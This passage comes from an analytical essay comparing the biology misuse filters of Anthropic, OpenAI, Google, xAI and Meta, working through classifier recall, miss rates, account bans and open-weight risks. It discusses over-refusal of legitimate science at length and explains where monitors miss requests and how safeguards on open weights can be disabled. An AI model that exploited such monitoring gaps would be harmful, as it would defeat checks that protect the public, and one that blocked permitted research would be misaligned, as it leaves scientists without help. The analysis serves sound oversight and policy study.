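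If that figure covers all biology fallbacks, Anthropic was willing to let through about 85% of what the launch filter caught just two months later. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of the next version, applies the 85% only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. On that wording, the fall in all biology fallbacks could be much smaller, depending on how many came from researchers.

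Anthropic's diagram of the change arranges biology requests along a line, from clearly harmless on the left, through very probably harmless and then dual-use, to clearly harmful on the right. Fable 5 answers requests to the left of a boundary and passes the rest to Opus. At launch, the boundary was far to the left. In August, Anthropic moved it to the right but stopped short of the dual-use requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks the requests between the boundary and the dual-use ones as a safety margin.

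A margin is useful because classifier scores are noisy. Suppose, using invented figures, that the scores of dual-use requests follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. To catch about 98% of them, the developer has to set the boundary at 0.6, which also blocks a harmless question that scores 0.65. If retraining halves the standard deviation to 0.05, the developer can move the boundary to 0.7 and let the harmless question through while still catching about 98% of the dual-use requests.

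A developer could also move the boundary to 0.7 without improving the classifier. Users would see the same drop in blocked requests, but the share of dual-use requests caught would fall to about 84%. Observers could distinguish the two cases only by the miss rate, the share of prohibited requests that get through.

Anthropic's August post gives no miss rate. The company says the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and the retraining makes this plausible. But outsiders cannot tell how much of the 85% came from more accurate classification and how much from a smaller margin. The detailed robustness results in the launch announcement are about cyberattacks, so they don't help.

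Because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

### Fable 5.2 and the gap to Mythos 5.2

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, kept the August biology filter. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, and Help Net Security reports that it blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing. If the two cuts are comparable, biology fallbacks are now at

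0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09

or about 9% of their level at launch. Anthropic says that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. They still block most biology research tasks.

The underlying model became more capable over the same period. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi's commentary on the system card, quotes results from an exercise in which expert teams worked with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again judged that the model had not reached CB-2. Zvi agreed, but wanted to know what score would have changed the decision.

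Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, so comparing their scores should show how much the filters reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks that a model carries out on a computer, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos. Anthropic attributes the 0.7-percentage-point gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened.

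The gap is too small to measure reliably. In September, Anthropic put the standard error on this benchmark at 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. If the November runs were similar and independent, the true gap could be around ten points in either direction.

A small gap would not show that the filter is mild, either. When Fable blocks a biology task in this kind of test, Opus 5 completes it and may still succeed. The gap is therefore roughly

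share of tasks blocked × (Mythos success rate − Opus success rate on those tasks)

Opus 5 scored 29.0% on the whole benchmark in September, about 46 points below Mythos 5.2. If the difference is similar on blocked tasks, a gap of 0.7 points means the filters blocked about 1.5% of tasks. This is good evidence that Fable's filters rarely interfere with this mix of scientific work, but it is almost no evidence of how often they interfere with virology or drug design.

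Protein design would be a better test, because Fable blocks molecular design. Anthropic reports 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 on a protein design benchmark but gives no score for Fable.

Anthropic blocks fewer requests than it did in June, but the September figures suggest that a scientist now loses much more capability when a request is blocked. The original Fable 5 scored 24.7% on Terminal-Bench-Science with its filters on, no better than Opus 5. Fable 5.2 scores 74.6%, and its blocked biology questions still go to Opus 5.

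### An anonymous biologist's objection

While Fable 5 was offline in June, an anonymous biologist published *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*. The biologist argues that Anthropic makes strong claims about biological danger on weak public evidence. They write that all technology is dual-use, so anyone who wants special restrictions on AI has to show that its harms are unusually large compared with its benefits, not just that a catastrophe is imaginable.

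The biologist also thinks that Anthropic misunderstands how biology advances, because drug discovery depends on slow experiments with living systems that no amount of intelligence can replace. For example, the biologist doubts that better dose selection by AI would help clinical trials much, since companies already choose doses carefully when a late-stage trial costs $100 million.

Anthropic's August post addresses some of the essay's points without mentioning it. Anthropic says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, with capabilities the actor could not find elsewhere. The post also cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which says that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

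The public evidence gives the biologist's objection some support. The viral-shell test is far from building a weapon, and Anthropic itself made most of the assessments behind the uplift claim. The reference to state programmes is weaker than it looks because Anthropic concedes in the system card that a determined, sophisticated state would have a significant chance of getting the unfiltered model anyway, for instance by stealing its weights, although it did not think such states were making this a priority. The broad filter makes most sense against groups that have money and trained staff but could not carry out such a theft.

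The argument about slow experiments both supports and weakens the essay's case. If experiments hold biology back more than thinking does, an AI model adds less to a weapons programme, but it also adds less to medicine, and patients lose less if it is blocked. The biologist still warns that restrictions could hold back a technology that would greatly speed up new therapies. Both claims can be true if the benefits arrive over decades as models improve, roughly as the essay argues, but the dangers could grow over the same period.

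The essay's complaint about everyday use was stronger. It warned that if every new model had Fable 5's launch filter, people could not ask about their own health or coursework, and a history of interest in biology might get everything they asked blocked. The classifiers do read Claude's memory of earlier chats, so the second warning is less exaggerated than it sounds. The August update fixed much of this problem for patients and students, but professional researchers still had to apply for special access.

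The biologist's last worry was that talk of danger invites heavy regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons and argued that governments should be able to block unsafe models. The essay treats the government's order against Fable 5 as a consequence of such talk, although it connects the order mainly with cybersecurity. The government has since let Anthropic restore access, so the order is limited evidence of lasting overregulation. But the government has kept a role in biology. Anthropic developed its access programme for life scientists with the US government, and in September only some US organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

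## OpenAI's staged monitoring and account enforcement

In July 2025, two months after Anthropic put its first biology filter on Opus 4, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level that requires extra safeguards under the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

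In tests, ChatGPT agent was no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments, and it did worse than experts at fixing faulty laboratory protocols. But it was better at piecing together scattered information. It answered four of ten hard questions from SecureBio that depend mainly on searching the literature, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.

OpenAI argued that its previous models were already on the edge of the threshold, and that several small improvements could together push a model over it, even if none looked important on its own. This reasoning is sensible for a threshold that no single test can locate, but it also makes the High rating hard to remove. Fourteen months later, OpenAI was still calling the rating precautionary.

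### High and Critical

OpenAI's High level covers models that can help novices create known threats. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places a model at the next level, Critical, if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. The two levels roughly match Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2.

Astra scored above OpenAI's indicative threshold on three of four tests for High, but one of those results depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. That test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that people rarely have without laboratory experience, and its threshold is 80%. Astra scored 63%. OpenAI then counted every refusal and partial answer as correct, which raised the score to 90%, so the result depended on about 16 questions that Astra had refused or only partly answered. Counting them as correct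 is the cautious choice, but more refusals make the test less informative about whether the model needs to refuse.

Astra fell short of the thresholds on all four current tests for Critical. In one, its predictions of how well variants of adeno-associated virus assemble had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results. The threshold was 0.600, and a simple baseline built on a specialised protein model scored 0.288. Dyno Therapeutics developed this test and also supplied the candidates for the viral-shell test that Anthropic cited when it widened Fable 5's filter. Both developers had therefore seen a general-purpose model beat specialised ones at a similar task. Anthropic responded with a much broader filter, while OpenAI compared the score with its threshold and kept its High safeguards. OpenAI's decision thus depended heavily on a threshold that it calls preliminary and could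 easily have set differently.

### What the policy separates

OpenAI's content policy divides biology by the kind of help a person would get. In 2025, OpenAI described these as its most important categories:

| Category | What it covers | What an ordinary user should get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological weaponization | Help associated with real weapons work and unlikely to have any legitimate use | A refusal |
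| High-risk dual-use biology | Help that gives real uplift in designing, modifying, growing, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating biological agent | A general answer without actionable detail |
| Low-risk dual-use biology | Scientific explanations and conceptual overviews | An answer |

OpenAI's policy allows a student to ask how a virus enters a cell but restricts answers that would help someone do the experiment. Fable 5's launch filter instead blocked questions by subject, so even one about giraffes could trigger it.

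OpenAI classifies requests as high-risk dual-use biology regardless of the user's purpose, and its definition expressly includes work on vaccines and medicines. If a vaccine developer can't get help with a failed virus experiment, OpenAI is applying its policy as written, unless her organisation has an exemption through trusted access.

### The two stages

When a researcher asks ChatGPT agent to compare published trials of a vaccine, a fast topical classifier first checks only whether the conversation concerns biology. Because it does, a slower language model, the reasoning monitor, then classifies the response under the policy's categories. A comparison of published trials is low-risk, so the researcher sees it. If she then asks for help troubleshooting her own experiment with a respiratory virus, the monitor should block a detailed answer.

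The system checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools, and the final answer. OpenAI applied it to all ChatGPT agent traffic and published error rates for each stage. Recall is the share of the targeted content a stage catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

| Stage | What it looks for | Test set | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
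| Topical classifier | Any biology | Examples representing real traffic, with synthetic labels | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | High-risk dual-use or weaponization content | Deliberately difficult examples, labelled by biology experts | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI set the topical classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. About a quarter of what it flags is not biology, but these mistakes do little harm because the reasoning monitor can still let the conversation through.

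The reasoning monitor's mistakes affect users. More than a third of its flags on the test set were wrong, and OpenAI acknowledges that it accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous content. The test set contained attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, as well as borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology, so ordinary questions should be much easier to classify.

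That doesn't mean precision is higher in real use, because violations are also much rarer there. Suppose 1,000 out of a million biology answers break the policy, and the monitor catches 838 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 10,000 answers, its precision is about 8%. If it wrongly flags 0.1%, its precision is about 46%. OpenAI's 64.7% figure isn't enough to tell which of these cases is closer to real use.

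### How the errors combine

The system blocks an answer only if both stages flag it, so

overall recall = topical classifier's recall × reasoning monitor's recall on what the classifier passes on

With the published figures, this gives an overall recall of 0.960 × 0.838 = 0.804, or about one miss in five. But the two figures come from different test sets, so multiplying them isn't really valid. The 0.960 covers all biology, and the classifier could do better or worse on dangerous biology. The 0.838 is for unusually hard cases, so 80% is probably too low for straightforward requests, though nobody can tell from these figures by how much.

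The formula implies that overall recall can't exceed the topical classifier's recall. If the classifier misses 4% of dangerous conversations, overall recall can't be higher than 96%, even with a perfect reasoning monitor. This is a good reason to tune the classifier for recall and leave precision to the monitor.

The model's own training is a further layer. On difficult prompts from testers with biosafety-relevant PhDs, ChatGPT agent responded safely 87.9% of the time without help from the monitoring. If the monitoring caught 80.4% of the remaining 12.1%, then

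0.121 × 0.196 = 0.024

which means that about 2.4% of these difficult prompts would still get an unsafe answer. This assumes that the layers fail independently, which is optimistic, since a prompt that confuses the model may well confuse the monitor too. If the monitoring caught only half of the model's failures, the figure would be about 6%. For Astra, OpenAI trained the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to make such shared failures less likely.

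Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely for harmless users. If each check on a tool call had a hypothetical 0.5% chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, a literature review with 50 tool calls would have a 22% chance of at least one. Biologists who give an agent long tasks could therefore run into the filter far more often than those who ask short questions, even at the same error rate per check.

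### Compared with one broad classifier

OpenAI could have used only the topical classifier and blocked everything it flagged. Anthropic did something close to this with Fable 5 at launch, but it sent the blocked questions to an older model.

To compare the designs, suppose that 30,000 out of a million conversations concern biology and 300 of those break the policy. Suppose also that the topical classifier's published detection rate for all biology conversations applies to the policy-breaking ones, and that the reasoning monitor wrongly flags 2% of the harmless conversations it checks. The traffic figures and the 2% are invented, and the other rates are OpenAI's.

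| | Topical classifier alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy-breaking conversations caught | 288 | 241 |
| Policy-breaking conversations missed | 12 | 59 |
| Other conversations blocked | about 38,800 | about 780 |
| Policy-breaking share of all blocks | about 1 in 136 | about 1 in 4 |

The reasoning monitor removes 98% of the broad classifier's wrongful blocks here but lets through 47 more violations, so it avoids about 800 wrongful blocks for each extra violation it misses. The broad classifier is the better choice only if the average extra miss does more harm than 800 wrongful blocks.

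Which design is better depends on who is breaking the policy. Let c again be the loss from a wrongful block, and L the expected loss from answering someone who means harm. If L is 10,000 times c and every violation comes from an attacker, the broad classifier is much better. But most people who ask for high-risk dual-use help are probably scientists. If only one in 1,000 is an attacker, the average loss from a miss is about 10 times c, and OpenAI's two-stage design is much better. If L is a million times c and the share of attackers is the same, the average loss is about 1,000 times c, and the broad classifier is slightly better. A developer with a very high estimate of L could therefore reasonably reject OpenAI's design even if it agreed with OpenAI about every error rate.

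The reasoning monitor also delays answers. In this example it would check about 39,000 conversations, or 4% of the traffic, and about three-quarters of them would concern biology. Most of the delay would therefore affect people with biology questions, including the many whose answers the monitor approves.

### From ChatGPT agent to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI kept the two stages in later models and added to them. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, released in mid-2026, it introduced activation classifiers, which read the model's internal computations while it writes, much as Anthropic's probes do. When the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply and runs a separate check, then either resumes the reply or ends it. A false alarm from an activation classifier should therefore only delay the answer. OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each model,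 and it reserves the pausing system for higher-risk uses.

The model behind these filters had also become more capable. OpenAI switched off its biology filters for SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), and the model set new highs on three of SecureBio's benchmarks. In August, OpenAI updated Sol and the smaller Luna model, and again treated both as High in biology, with the same safeguards.

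Astra has several topical classifiers, including some that read the model's activations and an updated version of the older type. A flag from any of them sends the conversation to the reasoning monitor. If two classifiers each missed 4% of biology conversations and their misses were unrelated, together they would miss 0.16%. Real misses overlap, so the gain is smaller, and the extra classifiers also send more harmless conversations to the monitor.

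The published scope has also widened. The 2025 definition of high-risk dual-use biology covered self-replicating agents but not toxins. OpenAI's list of what the monitor should block for Astra includes improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin, and scaling up a restricted process. The earlier policy may have covered some of this in practice, since OpenAI published only its most important categories.

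OpenAI also tested Astra's two stages together, on a mixture of borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from its investigators and synthetic examples. Testing them together is better than multiplying their separate recall figures, because it accounts for any overlap in their errors. The test cases were still chosen to be hard, so the results don't give the error rate for ordinary biology questions.

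Outside testers found weaknesses in early versions of ChatGPT agent's safeguards, and OpenAI says it fixed several of them. Four private firms found no attack on Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

### Reviewing and banning accounts

OpenAI puts so much emphasis on account enforcement because it thinks a novice would need repeated, tailored help over weeks or months to carry out an attack. It therefore worries more about a long series of bad answers than about a single one.

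Suppose the monitoring catches 80.4% of an attacker's requests and OpenAI bans the account at the fifth catch. The attacker then gets, on average,

5 × 0.196 / 0.804 = 1.2

answers before losing the account. A project that needs 30 answers would take about 25 accounts, which gives OpenAI many chances to notice. The calculation assumes that misses are unrelated, however. A monitor that misses one request will probably miss similar ones, and an attacker in that position might never reach the fifth catch.

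OpenAI usually tries other measures before banning an account. After reviewing an Astra account that has crossed a risk threshold, it may add monitoring, block more content, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or restrict the account's use of advanced biology. In the most worrying cases, it may suspend or ban the account. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that one person's behaviour is less likely to make the others lose access.

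OpenAI trained Astra with a second refusal boundary that covers a wider range of dual-use questions. The company can switch this boundary on for high-risk users, so two people can get different answers to the same question.

This makes sense if an account's history helps distinguish attackers from legitimate users. Suppose one in 100,000 people asking about a virus means harm, and a certain pattern of requests is 100 times as common among attackers as among everyone else. Seeing the pattern raises the probability that the person means harm to about one in 1,000. If the pattern is only twice as common among attackers, the probability rises to one in 50,000. Repeated questions about a single pathogen are probably closer to the second case, because virologists ask them as part of their work. OpenAI also looks for signs of malicious intent and for escalation, which should help. But it counts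 repeated attempts to get actionable help that crosses its policy boundary too, and a virologist rephrasing a blocked question could look much the same.

In the published test of enforcement, in 2025, OpenAI sent two days of its hired testers' traffic through the review process, and its staff banned every tester who had been active. The result is encouraging about catching attackers, but it doesn't show how often staff would ban ordinary virologists by mistake, because the sample contained none. OpenAI now calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" for dual-use work.

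### Wrongful refusals

OpenAI's claim that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessor covers all subjects, and in biology the change went the other way. OpenAI reports these results for the models' trained behaviour, without the monitoring:

| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Dual-use requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 8.3% |
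| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.8% | 98.0% | 3.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98.5% | 96.2% | 4.2% |

OpenAI describes Astra's result as a slight regression in return for much better safety. These figures support that description, although the rate of wrongful refusals doubled. GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the cheaper models released later in September, refused even more harmless requests than Astra. If strictness depended only on danger, Luna should be the most permissive of the three, since it scored lowest on the tests for High. The more likely explanation is that smaller models are worse at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones.

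SecureBio's test of Astra with safeguards on supports the same conclusion. On SecureBio's BioTIER questions, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted it to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. If real users sent 1,000 harmless requests for each one that should be refused, a hypothetical ratio, Astra would refuse about 220 more harmless requests than Sol for each extra request it rightly refused.

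OpenAI does not publish the figure a biologist would most want, the share of legitimate biology requests that it blocks in real use. None of these figures measures it, because the refusal table leaves out the monitoring, the 2025 precision figures come partly from deliberately hard cases, and BioTIER is a set of test questions, not a sample of what people ask. The system cards for ChatGPT agent and Astra also do not report how many accounts OpenAI has restricted or banned over biology, how many of those decisions were mistakes, or how long the extra checks take.

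Even a published false-positive rate would not include the vaccine developer's case, because under OpenAI's policy, blocking her is correct. The most informative number in the table for her may be the 97.0% of dual-use requests that Astra handles safely, since "safely" means the answer withholds the detail she needs.

OpenAI could produce a much better estimate fairly easily, because it already has biology experts who review flagged accounts. By judging a random sample of 1,000 blocked biology conversations, they could estimate the share from apparently legitimate users to within about three percentage points, apart from errors in their own judgement. The topical classifier's counts would provide a rough total of biology conversations for comparison.

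## The filters of Google, xAI and Meta

Google and Meta have each defined the level of danger that calls for extra safeguards, but it is much harder to establish how their biology filters work. In 2025 xAI went further, listing the biology its filters should catch and setting a limit on how often its models could answer restricted questions. By mid-2026 its safety policy no longer included either. A company can have a strict filter without describing it publicly, so the missing details below are not evidence that a filter is lax.

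### Google's critical capability level

Google's safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, is built around critical capability levels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* defines such a level as the minimal set of capabilities a model without safeguards would need to pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google calls the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons uplift level 1. A model reaches it if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm "at severe scale". This definition comes from version 3.0 of the framework, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies.

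Expected harm depends on more than the model. Suppose 20 groups a year try to make a weapon, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI, and a success would kill 50,000 people. The expected harm is

20 × 0.0001 × 50,000 = 100 deaths a year

A model that doubles each group's chance adds another 100. If only two groups are trying, the same model adds 10. These figures are invented. Applying Google's definition literally requires estimating how many people want such weapons, as well as testing the model. OpenAI and Anthropic define their lower thresholds by what someone with basic training could do with the model's help, which is easier to test but measures the harm less directly.

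Google measures the added harm against a world without generative AI. OpenAI similarly compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Neither baseline includes today's chatbots, so a model can reach either threshold even if a rival's model already gives the same help.

Rivals can still affect Google's safeguards in another way. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a review of safety claims from 2025, quotes Google as saying that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

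Google sets an alert threshold below the critical level to warn the company that a model may reach that level before the next round of tests. For example, if models gained about 10 points on a test between rounds, and the critical level corresponded to a score of 80, an alert at 70 would give Google one round's notice. A model can therefore trigger the alert while Google is still uncertain how close the model is to the critical level.

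Google first acknowledged in August 2025 that one of its models might have dangerous biological capabilities. According to AI Lab Watch, the company had claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked them, but said that the newer Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) lists that model as the company's most advanced for complex tasks as of February 2026. Google placed it below the critical level but still put safeguards on it.

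OpenAI, by contrast, placed ChatGPT agent above its threshold as a precaution. Both models were released with filters, so a model's official status is a poor guide to how strict its filter is.

Much less is clear about the filter itself. Google used classifiers on Deep Think, but AI Lab Watch found almost no information about them in the company's report, which did not specify whether they blocked harmful answers. The Google DeepMind paper on probes for Gemini is far more detailed, but its error rates are for cyberattacks.

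### What xAI decided to restrict

xAI, which also trades as SpaceXAI, published the most specific scope of the three companies in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). The company identified steps in making a biological or chemical weapon at which its models should not give detailed information or substantial assistance. It chose them with SecureBio, the think tank RAND, the US standards institute NIST and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC).

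Some of the steps, such as planning an attack or getting around controls on restricted supplies, have little to do with ordinary science. Others cover a great deal of it, including the mechanisms behind traits such as how easily a pathogen spreads, and laboratory methods for growing or genetically altering pathogens that infect animals.

xAI calls these topics narrow, but a vaccine developer who grows an animal virus in cell culture is inside them. So, on a literal reading, is a student who asks in detail why one influenza strain spreads better than another. OpenAI's policy would treat the student's question as low-risk and answer it. On paper, then, xAI's scope was at least as broad as OpenAI's in this area.

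The student would probably still have got an answer, because xAI allowed its models to give information that is easy for anyone to find, for example through a web search. That exemption is sensible, but it makes classification harder, because the classifier has to determine whether the particular fact is easy to find as well as recognise the topic. A classifier that can only recognise the topic will block the student. xAI also reserved the right to lift the restrictions for vetted users such as safety auditors and large business customers.

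The framework provides for filters on both questions and answers. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published a month earlier, describes only an input filter, which rejects a question before the model sees it. An input filter takes little compute and runs quickly, but it has to predict what the answer would contain. Unlike Anthropic's classifiers, it can't let an ambiguous question through and stop the answer later, so it probably has to block more ambiguous questions to achieve the same miss rate.

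### The one-in-twenty target

xAI's 2025 framework allowed the release of a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test, which the company had built with SecureBio. The other developers' thresholds measure what a model can do with its safeguards off, whereas xAI's target measured how often the model helped, so it applied equally to weak and strong models.

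Grok 4.1's input filter was within the target on its own. It missed 3% of single-message requests for restricted biology, and its miss rate for restricted chemistry rounded to zero. It missed more when the requests came with an attempt to manipulate it. The overall answer rate on plain requests should have been lower than the filter's miss rate, because the model could refuse some of the requests that got through.

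These figures are good evidence that the filter recognised plainly worded requests like the ones xAI had collected. Whether they show more than that depends on the test, and xAI did not say how many questions it contained. Three misses in 100 questions would be compatible with a true miss rate from 0.6% to 8.5%, so the filter might not meet the target. With 30 misses in 1,000, the range would be about 2.0% to 4.3%.

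The mix of questions matters too. Suppose a test has 180 blatant requests and 20 subtle ones. A filter that catches every blatant request but misses 9 of the subtle ones has a miss rate of 4.5%, so it would pass. But it misses nearly half of the subtle requests, the kind a careful attacker is most likely to send.

xAI's test included harmless questions, but the release condition covered only the restricted ones. The condition therefore set a minimum strictness for the filter but no maximum, and a filter that blocked all biology would also pass, with a score of zero. The Grok 4.1 card gives no false-positive rate for the filter.

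xAI found out for itself how much a fixed test can hide. In its earlier model cards, the company had reported refusal results from a set of several thousand harmful requests in six languages. It later discovered that a mistake in the settings had limited those tests to English. When it ran the full set on Grok 4.1, the model answered 5% of the requests in one mode and 7% in the other. AI Lab Watch gives xAI's earlier figure for Grok 4 as 0%. The two models are different and the set covers all kinds of harmful requests, so the language error may not explain the whole gap, but nobody could have seen the problem from the earlier score.

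By April 2026, the rate on this set was back to 0.00, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). For the biology and chemistry filter, xAI no longer gave a number and said only that it refused "almost all direct requests".

### The newer framework and Grok 4.6

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, includes neither the 1-in-20 target nor the list of restricted steps. The company now describes its filters as classifiers for questions on CBRN topics, a description that could cover almost any scope. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found a similar problem across the industry, where five developers, including all three in this section, had published fuller frameworks that sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

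xAI also changed its description of what triggers heightened safeguards. In 2025 the trigger was a request with a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of contributing to mass violence or weapons of mass destruction. In 2026 it was a request that demonstrated an intent to develop, use or spread such weapons. Read literally, the new wording is much kinder to the vaccine developer, whose request carries some risk but no bad intent. However, the same document describes xAI's most basic safeguard as training models to decline requests with clear intent to engage in "criminal or dual-use activity", and her work is certainly dual-use. The wording alone can't settle whether the filter became looser.

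In August, xAI said that Grok 4.6 scored below the June framework's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the framework for those thresholds, but the framework gives no scores to compare with the model's. Without safeguards, Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Earlier Grok cards list a human baseline of 22% for this test, though xAI may have used different versions of it. xAI concludes that the model offers limited practical help to "an already-trained actor", which leaves open how much it would help a novice.

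xAI says it adds input and topical filters to Grok 4.6 on "some deployment surfaces", meaning some of the products and services through which people use the model. The card does not list them. Elsewhere, the safeguards are the model's training and its standing instructions. The same question could therefore meet different safeguards depending on the product.

The card contains three figures for refusals in biology and chemistry:

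| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous biology requests refused | 97.9% | 100.0% |
| Dangerous chemistry requests refused | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| Most severe dual-use biology requests refused | 83.3% | 90.7% |

The last row is the most relevant to scientists, because xAI describes those requests as non-malicious. xAI counts a higher refusal rate on them as an improvement. A biologist with a legitimate question of this kind should expect Grok to refuse it about nine times in ten, and possibly more often, since xAI ran most of its biology tests with the production safeguards switched off. The tests behind the first two rows also contain harmless questions, so xAI could have reported how often Grok refused those, as it did for cybersecurity, where the rate was 0.0%.

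LatchBio, a biology software company, tested Grok 4.6 with laboratory-style tasks, some of which concealed a hazard. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that the model refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks, the highest rate of any model tested. Its score of 100% on xAI's own biology requests is therefore a poor predictor of how it handles dangerous work that looks like ordinary research.

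Nearly all of those refusals came from the model itself rather than a filter. LatchBio reports that the other models it tested relied overwhelmingly on separate moderation. Having the model decide what to refuse could help scientists, since a model that reasons about an experiment's purpose can use more information than a filter that recognises topics. However, mistaken refusals are harder to fix when they are trained into the model than when they come from a filter.

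xAI says it considers the risk from refusing useful biology "equally serious" to the risk of helping an attacker. In the decision rule from the first section, this suggests a high c, the harm from a wrongful block. But xAI can't set the score threshold from this alone. Even if the two total harms were exactly equal, the company would still need to know how much each would change if it moved the threshold slightly.

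xAI's response to a flag also makes c higher than it would be at Anthropic. A user who triggers the 2025 filter gets a brief message declining to answer, and xAI says it never falls back to another model or silently reduces a model's ability. A researcher at least knows which model she is using. But when Grok blocks her question she gets nothing, whereas a blocked Fable 5 user usually gets an answer from Opus.

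Besides refusing individual requests, xAI monitors sessions and users for patterns of misuse. It may revoke the accounts of people involved in a serious incident, and in 2025 it added that it might notify the police. Unlike OpenAI, xAI does not describe any steps between refusing a request and revoking an account, so it is unclear what a virologist with several flagged questions should expect.

### Meta's thresholds and the open-weight Muse Glimmer

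Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which METR quotes as it stood in December 2025, starts from three outcomes that the company wants to prevent:

- people with low or moderate skill gain access to known weapons of medium impact
- highly skilled people make high-impact biological weapons comparable to known ones
- highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities

The first and last roughly match the two levels that Anthropic and OpenAI use. Neither company has a threshold that directly matches the middle one, in which experts make a weapon of a known kind.

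Meta then asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario leading to one of these outcomes. If a model reaches the critical level and Meta cannot reduce the risk, the company says it will stop development. The word "uniquely" could make a large difference. Suppose two rival models can already guide a small group through complex laboratory work, and Meta builds one that does it equally well. On a plain reading, Meta's model does not uniquely enable anything, so it stays below the critical level. It could still reach the threshold under Google's definition, because Google's baseline leaves out rival models too.

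This version of the framework predates the Muse models, which Meta began releasing in April 2026, and Meta has since updated the framework. Readers therefore can't tell from the 2025 thresholds whether Muse Spark reached one, or what a filter on that model would cover.

How Meta distributes a Muse model matters at least as much as the model's threshold. A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can filter every request. If Meta found that its filter was blocking nursing students or missing a kind of dangerous request, it could correct the filter for everyone at once.

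Muse Glimmer is an open-weight model, so the people who run it can leave the filter out or set its scope and threshold themselves. A hospital might run Glimmer behind a very strict filter while a hobbyist runs it with none, so a published false-positive rate for Glimmer would apply only to the installation where it was measured.

Trained refusals come with the weights, but AI Lab Watch points out that whoever controls the weights can easily disable safeguards. When people run Glimmer on their own computers, Meta cannot review their conversations or enforce its rules by suspending accounts, and it cannot recall the copies.

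The developer of a hosted model can start with a cautious filter and loosen it as evidence comes in, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A developer that releases open weights makes its main decision once, before release, and that decision has to cover every later use of the model. It therefore relies mostly on the capability threshold for the protection that a filter would otherwise provide. Underestimating the model in testing is also a much more serious mistake, because the company cannot add the missing safeguard later. The effect of open weights on the overall risk depends on how much help such a model really gives.

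### Five questions for each company

A dash marks a point on which the sources above leave the answer open. It does not mean that the company has no safeguard.

| Question | Google | xAI | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which threshold applies, and has a model reached it? | CBRN uplift level 1. Google placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below it in February 2026. | xAI places Grok 4.6 below its thresholds. Their values: — | Three outcomes, judged by how far a model enables them (2025). Status of the Muse models: — |
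| What does the filter cover? | CBRN risks. Detailed scope: — | A list of restricted steps in 2025; only "CBRN" topics in 2026. | — |
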